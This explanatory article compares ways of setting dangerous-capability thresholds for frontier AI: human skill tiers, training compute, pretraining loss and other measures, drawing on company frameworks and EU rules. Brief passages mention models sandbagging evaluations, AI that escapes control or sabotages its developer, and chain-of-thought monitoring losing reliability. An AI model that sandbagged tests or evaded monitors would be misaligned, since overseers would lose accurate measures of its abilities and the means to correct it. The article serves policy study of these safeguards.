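# Ways to define dangerous AI capability thresholds without human skill levels

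## What a capability threshold is, and why some want one without human skill levels

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an AI system must add stronger safeguards or stop work on it. Thresholds are central to the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in late 2023, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI. The frameworks cover a short list of extreme harms, mainly from biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe" harms, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

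Most frameworks define at least some of their thresholds using human skill levels. Under these thresholds, a model counts as dangerous once it can help a novice do what previously took training, or once it can do the work of an expert or a whole team. Critics of this approach would rather define thresholds by properties of the model, the task or the expected harm.

### From a measurement to an obligation

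Every threshold ties a measurement to an obligation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve company frameworks, describes this link as an if-then rule: if an indicator of risk reaches a set value, an indicator of control, such as the strength of the company's security, must also reach a set value. A company that cannot meet the control requirement should pause.

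Developers usually make the decision in two steps, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. First, they establish whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without further safeguards. If it does, they judge whether the model is safe enough to release, or to train further, once those safeguards are in place.

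OpenAI applied such a threshold in the summer of 2026. Its framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path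 to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. The threshold contributed to the slowdown, but OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident.

Other obligations are less binding. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two lists for each threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do itself and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry list if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

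### How developers measure a model

Developers build a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior), developers shape the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The timing matters for thresholds because a developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but can test the finished model's skills, such as breaking into a computer network, only after spending most of the money.

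Testers usually measure skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark score records what a model did under test conditions, which can fall well short of what it can do. Testers' efforts to close this gap are called elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N sampling, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but the omission shows how easily a score can depend on the tester as well as the model.

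Weak elicitation leads to false negatives, in which the test clears a dangerous model. A false positive occurs when the test flags a harmless model. No measure avoids both, and how much each matters depends on what happens after the test.

### Filters and decision rules

People can use a threshold as a filter, to choose which models to examine more closely, or as a decision rule, to determine which models a company may train or release. Much of the disagreement about how to measure AI comes from people who have different uses in mind.

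Suppose developers train a hundred models in a year, and five of them are dangerous. A crude but cheap measure flags forty models, including all five. It works very well as a filter, because evaluators can skip the other sixty models without missing a dangerous one. It would be hard to defend as a decision rule, because it would block thirty-five harmless models in order to stop five dangerous ones. A slow, expensive laboratory study that identifies exactly the five dangerous models would make a good decision rule but a poor filter, because nobody could afford to run it on all hundred.

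Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the standard example. Developers can measure it easily, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds warns that improved algorithms can put dangerous abilities into smaller models that fall below a compute threshold, while evaluators may have to assess large models whose abilities are benign. Drawing on a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, the Forum concludes that compute is "at best" an initial filter.

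Experts outside the companies broadly share this view. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in the fall of 2024. The respondents disagreed about how much compute should matter, but widely agreed that it should not alone determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They also generally favored using several types of threshold for different purposes. The survey's organizers acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they are.

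### Human skill tiers in current frameworks

Some thresholds describe the person whom a model could help. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. (This is the threshold in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on December 2.) OpenAI's High threshold for these weapons similarly covers meaningful help to "novice" actors, which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

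Other thresholds describe the person whose work a model could do. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few "world-leading specialists" it would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic puts the number of these specialists in the hundreds. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Meta's 2025 framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of a capability that could make a threat scenario possible.

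None of these companies relies on human skill levels alone. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, and does not refer to novices or experts.

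These alternative definitions have already mattered. Astra met the cybersecurity wording. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared its own AI research threshold met on November 10, 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, the company had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. A threshold about the pace of research can be crossed without any single model having matched any particular human.

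### The case against human tiers

One objection is that people vary. A physics graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory and a microbiology graduate with two years at the bench both have a basic technical background. A model might help one a great deal and the other hardly at all, so the result of a test depends on whom the evaluators recruit. Another objection is that the comparison is tied to a past date. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Volunteers whose skills and habits still resemble those baselines become harder to find each year.

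A human scale also cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better than the best specialists at a task from one that is vastly better. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The phrase specifies which human level the model must exceed, but not by how much. The other definition avoids this problem by using time. It requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

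AI systems can also have more uneven skills than people do. Related skills tend to occur together in people. A specialist who can design a biological agent will usually know how to check that it works, so a job title is a reasonable summary of what the person can do. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covers design, validation, formulation and dissemination, and a model could surpass every living specialist at design while failing at formulation. There is no good answer to whether such a model is "at the level of" a specialist, but one can still assess whether a team could succeed with its help.

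Anthropic's experience gives the critics some support. Until February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. That month Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". This is one company's account of one threshold, and some of the difficulty may have come from the tests rather than from the human comparison. Still, a threshold works badly if it becomes harder to tell whether a model has crossed it as models get closer to it.

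### The case for human tiers

The simplest defense of human skill levels is that they are easy to understand. A legislator or a board member knows roughly what a science graduate can do, and can form an opinion about whether such a person should have help with a chemical weapon. Few of them could form an opinion about a number of arithmetic operations or a score on a statistical index. Someone would still have to explain why a particular score is dangerous, and the explanation would probably end by describing what people could do with the model.

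Human tiers also indicate who could cause harm, which is probably the better argument for using them. Lack of expertise is one of the main barriers to mass-casualty weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum counts "enabling low-skilled actors" to build weapons once restricted to well-resourced states among the central worries. If one person in a million would carry out such an attack given the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.0005 among 500 specialists who already have the skill, and ten among ten million science graduates who gain it from a model. The real figures are unknown, and specialists may differ from graduates in temperament as well as in number. But the tier is a proxy for how many people could cause harm, which compute figures and benchmark scores don't measure.

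This second argument applies to misuse, and is much weaker when the concern is an AI system that sabotages its developer or accelerates AI research, because those risks don't depend on helping a human attacker. Human tiers are therefore easiest to defend when the question is whether a model would help a novice build a known weapon. They are hardest to defend when a model is supposed to equal or replace the best researchers in the world, which is where both Anthropic and OpenAI have added measures of pace.

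A threshold that drops the comparison with novices or experts can still be imprecise if it depends on undefined words like "significantly". Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### Six alternatives and three tests

The alternatives fall into six types. Some already appear in company frameworks alongside tiers based on human skill levels. Others come from research groups such as Epoch AI, which publishes an index of AI capabilities, and from academics who study evaluation, including Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo.

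| Family | What it measures | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Heim and Koessler, as a first filter |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting text the model has not seen | OpenAI, which proposes the closely related measure of perplexity |
| Composite capability score | One number computed from results on many benchmarks | Epoch AI publishes one; Anthropic refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" |
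| Cognitive demands | How much of each mental ability a task requires, and how far the model can keep up | Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues |
| End-to-end task success | Whether the model completes every step of a dangerous task without human help | OpenAI, in some of its Critical thresholds |
| Estimated harm | The probability and size of the damage | Koessler and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues |

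We can compare such different measures with three tests. The first is validity, which means models above the line are more dangerous than models below it. Even an exact measure can fail this test, as a count of arithmetic operations does when a small model turns out to have a dangerous skill.

Gameability is the extent to which someone can change a measure's result without changing the danger. A developer might train a model to do well or badly on a particular benchmark, or put little effort into elicitation. The model itself might sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed worried especially about gaming by developers, since a company that measures its own risk has a financial reason to find that the risk is below the threshold.

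Regulatory usability is whether a law can apply the measure. Those experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, governments can enforce, and will not soon be out of date. A regulator needs to know what to count and when to count it, and must be able to defend the result if a company disputes it.

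## Training compute as a first filter

AI laws began using training compute thresholds early, partly because applying them doesn't require testing a model. Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute with simple arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

### Counting the operations

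A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore recommend a simple approximation for most cases:

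training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two. The approximation leaves out some extra computation that long passages of text require. When Erben and colleagues included it for the Meta model, the total rose by only about 6%.

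Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the chips achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, within the usual range of 20% to 60%, the run would have taken about 67 days. An outsider who knows the size of a company's data center can use this calculation to estimate the largest run that would fit in it.

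Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published detail and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size matter only for models close to the threshold.

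### What belongs in the count

The approximation assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and activates only a few at a time. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting every parameter gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the active ones gives 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. The European Commission offers the approximation only for models that use all their parameters, but its general formula also excludes inactive parameters because it multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

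The Commission also counts the operations used before training to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models produce, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model only makes predictions. A 405-billion-parameter model that wrote ten trillion tokens, of which the developer kept one trillion, would use 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a fifth of what Llama 3.1 405B took to train. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining budget, though it considers phi-4 an extreme case.

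Experts have disagreed about whether to count the compute used in post-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count pretraining alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and remeasuring every fine-tuned version would have been a heavy burden. The Commission counts both stages, and later developments have supported its approach. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, for which post-training used about 20% of the compute.

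Compute is also harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because producing attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

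The Commission does not require developers to count the computing used for safety tests or failed experiments. They can also exclude the computing used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the large "parent" models from which smaller ones learn.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission reasons that this much retraining will probably change the model significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach that level.

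A limit of one third may be too high. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise the score of an experimental model, R1-Zero, from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics contest, with a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. Another company making the same change to an existing model would have stayed below the limit. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as the provider, but it would not learn of the change from the compute count alone.

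### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, linked to it by three imperfect correlations. More compute generally improves a model's ability to predict text, better prediction generally comes with greater capability, and more capable models can generally do more harm. Capable models also attract more users, who rely on them for more important work, so their failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler defend the proxy because it has practical advantages that more accurate measures lack.

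The most important advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before a large run starts, because they have to reserve chips and money in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can usually be confident one to three weeks before the main run begins that it will cross a threshold. A company can then secure its systems against theft before it trains the model.

Outsiders can also check a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can do this without seeing the customer's model or data. A developer that cuts its compute while using the same methods will generally produce a weaker model, so the simplest way to stay below the threshold also reduces the danger.

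Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the main training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most small companies.

Regulators in other fields use crude filters too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society. Having that many users makes a platform worth examining but doesn't show that it is harmful. From examples like this, Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final obligations. They would require companies whose models exceed a training compute threshold to notify regulators, test the models and take a few precautions, which the companies could drop if the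 tests showed they were unnecessary.

### Using compute as a cap

Some proposed international treaties would instead ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. This conflicts with Heim and Koessler's rule, because it bases the most drastic obligation on one of the crudest measures.

Supporters of a cap reasonably reply that governments trying to prevent a dangerous model from existing cannot wait to test it. They need a measure that is available in advance and that rival countries can check without seeing each other's secrets. Compute meets both requirements better than any test of ability. For people who think that no existing test could show a sufficiently advanced model to be safe, blocking some harmless models is acceptable.

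The greater difficulty is keeping a cap effective as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that AI training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to catch the same capability, or monitor a very large share of the world's chips from the beginning. Chips also become about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a given capability about fifteenfold in two years.

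An outdated compute filter causes regulators to test the wrong models, while an outdated compute cap in a treaty would let a country comply and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent. The cap would also be hard to update, because treaties are hard to amend.

### Hooker's objections

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published an essay against them in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument for policymakers. (Cohere develops language models itself, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.)

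Hooker mainly objects that more compute no longer reliably produces a better model. Developers can improve a model by cleaning its training data, refining the model after pretraining or changing its design. Cohere notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and that its own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

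These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare parameters rather than compute. A small model can use more compute than a larger one if it trains on much more text. The European Commission lists a model with 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and one with 3.8 billion that used only 7.5 × 10^22. The better-performing models in Cohere's examples were also newer. The comparisons show that newer small models can outperform older large ones, but not that the most capable models at any given time come from small training runs.

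Hooker also objects that neither the European threshold nor the American one, which a now-defunct executive order set at 10^26 operations, has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues largely concede this. Hooker criticized the rules for not explaining how to count operations that use less precise numbers, but the Commission has since counted all operations equally. She is right that risk depends on a model's data, safeguards and uses as well as its abilities, and Heim and Koessler make the same point.

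One of Cohere's complaints, made in July 2024, was that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators might overlook near-term risks. That complaint is out of date, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, is a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, puts these efficiency gains at twofold to sixfold a year, while the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

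*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher figure. Its central estimate is that the most advanced algorithms improve about ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to 40-fold. It estimates how much extra compute raises ability among models trained with the same recipe, then attributes the remaining improvement between models to better algorithms. Because this method starts from benchmark results, "better algorithms" includes anything that raises scores without more training compute, such as better data.

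The table shows how much compute a developer would need, after two years, to match a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.8 × 10^23 |
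| 9 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 40 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, high end | 6.3 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest estimated rate of improvement in training efficiency, a model with the same abilities could be trained with compute well below the threshold within two years. But the estimates vary too much for a regulator to use them to set a reliable schedule for lowering the threshold.

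A yearly average may also wrongly suggest that progress is steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern training methods with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of 2023's models. Most of this came from a single change, the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That change gave a gain of roughly 350 times, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

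The gains also depended heavily on scale. In very small training runs, all the innovations tested produced a combined gain of only about eightfold. This slightly strengthens the case for compute thresholds, because developers who stay far below the threshold may benefit less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. It also means that another change as large as the transformer could make a threshold obsolete almost immediately.

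### Ability that the count misses

Regulators could in principle account for steady algorithmic progress by revising the compute threshold. Epoch AI thinks this will not be enough, because developers now improve models in ways that a single training compute total doesn't capture.

Its main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would barely have changed the results.

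OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so these are informed guesses. Some of the improvement also comes from o1 spending longer on each answer. Still, the gap is so large that it would be hard to defend a simple total, which counts an operation of reasoning training the same as an operation of pretraining.

Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training occupies most of a developer's chips. Total training compute would then reflect the amount of reasoning training, but it still wouldn't show how much more ability each operation had produced.

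Training compute also cannot indicate the most a model will be able to do, because a model can become more capable after training. Users can increase inference compute, the computing a model does when someone uses it, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Companies can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Erben and colleagues consider inference compute outside the scope of thresholds for developers because it is used after the model leaves the developer. That is a sensible division of legal responsibility, but it means that the thresholds don't account for these later gains in capability.

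In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Under the Commission's guidance, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total, so a student can fall below the compute threshold even if its teacher was far above it. The regulator will probably know about the teacher, and tests of the teacher should give some idea of what the student can do. That information is less helpful if the student belongs to a different company, or if its developer removes the teacher's safeguards.

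Specialized biology models are probably the hardest case for a compute threshold. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous agent even if it can't write English. The danger comes from what the model learned, which training compute doesn't measure. The 2023 US executive order addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that use biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Heim and Koessler also accept that some low-compute models could be very risky, and would rely partly on other rules to cover them.

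The European approach has a gap for specialized models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. It says a weather model would fall outside this category even if it were trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, so would a model that only designs proteins, however much training compute it used.

### The reply that compute only selects models for testing

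Defenders of compute thresholds answer most of these objections by arguing that compute only has to identify the models worth testing. Epoch AI has criticized these thresholds but accepts much of this argument. It expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute, and suggests that regulators use compute to decide which models to scrutinize.

Erben and colleagues would use training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising the threshold as training runs grow, rather than tie a number of operations to a level of ability. This addresses much of the problem of algorithmic progress. Leading developers also adopt more efficient methods and have tended to use the compute they save to train larger models. Ranking models by compute can therefore still help identify the most advanced ones, even when a fixed amount of compute no longer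 indicates the same level of ability.

The reply that compute is only a first filter before testing works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because developers of those models only have to do some paperwork and a round of tests. It is much less convincing when the filter misses a dangerous model, because nobody will run the tests that were supposed to make up for the crude measure.

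A compute threshold that rises with the largest models will miss more dangerous models over time. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can help design a new pathogen. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do the same about two years later. By then it might be well outside the 20 largest models, but the pathogen would be just as dangerous. Erben and colleagues expect abilities to spread this way, and would generally rely on other regulatory tools before lowering the threshold.

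Under European law, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. That could cover a distilled model or one that another company has retrained with little compute, as long as someone notices what the model can do.

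## Pretraining loss as a shared limit between laboratories

If developers train a better model with the same number of operations, its compute count stays the same, but its pretraining loss, the average error it makes in predicting text it has not seen, is usually lower. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that loss is a good research tool but a poor limit. To make their cases, both published figures that AI companies had rarely shared.

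### From probabilities to loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure loss, testers take a text that the model did not train on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct one. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives these probabilities:

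| Correct next token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.30, so the perplexity is 10. This is the perplexity the model would have if it gave ten tokens equal probability at each step. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.16, the loss would fall to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5.

Prediction is equivalent to compression because an ideal code uses short labels for likely tokens and long ones for unlikely tokens. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so raising the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.16, an eightfold increase, saves three bits. The compressed file's size is the sum of the bits for every token in the text, which is the model's total loss in different units. Anyone with the same model can then reconstruct the text from the file.

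Loss reflects gains in training efficiency because it measures the result of training rather than the number of operations. These gains are now large. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss some of the most capable models.

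### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. The article reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same private sample of the company's code.

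| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model or capability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | The level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics; GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 |
| 0.732 | An unreleased model from November 2026 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | "Further transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects but cannot specify |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one.

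His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI relies heavily on this method. Pachocki (2026) had warned in *An Alien Mind*, a September essay, that it was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining lets models do more without writing out any reasoning. This connects loss to danger more specifically than general ability does, because models with lower loss can do more thinking that monitors cannot read.

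Loss also has practical advantages. Benchmarks become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly, while loss keeps falling. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal the same day. On November 30 he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, discussed it in an essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the two want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity as the measure but do not propose a specific limit, since Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast.

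Choosing a loss limit would be difficult because developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well but learn which skills accompany it only afterward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting advanced AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A company could therefore set a limit of 0.70 and discover that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.73.

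### How fast the loss is falling

A limit on pretraining loss is supposed to give researchers time to improve monitoring, so it matters how fast loss falls. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from its November model to a loss of 0.70 in two or three months, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate.

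It isn't clear that ability has sped up to match, since METR's researchers found no similar break in two composite capability scores, Epoch AI's and their own. Three of them suggested an explanation in a note on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI may have relied on these gains before 2026 and on better pretraining since. METR describes the note as a less thoroughly reviewed hypothesis.

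Another explanation would make the acceleration less alarming. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep decline in loss is partly OpenAI catching up and need not continue. But METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which suggests that OpenAI's earlier difficulties do not fully explain the acceleration.

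The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement, partly because recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

### Why the companies' numbers do not compare

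Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. Three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, reached 0.237, and an unreleased November model reached 0.225. These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that does not mean Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

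Losses reported by different companies are hard to compare, partly because each company tests on its own private sample of text, and predictable text gives a lower loss than surprising text for any model. A single sample also usually mixes many kinds of writing. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured models separately on 546 domains of English and code, instead of assuming that a result on one kind of text would hold for others.

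The other reason is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models can predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 40, yet have different average losses per token. The average is 1.0 if the tokenizer splits the passage into 40 tokens and 0.8 if it splits it into 50. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to a naive common limit than they are.

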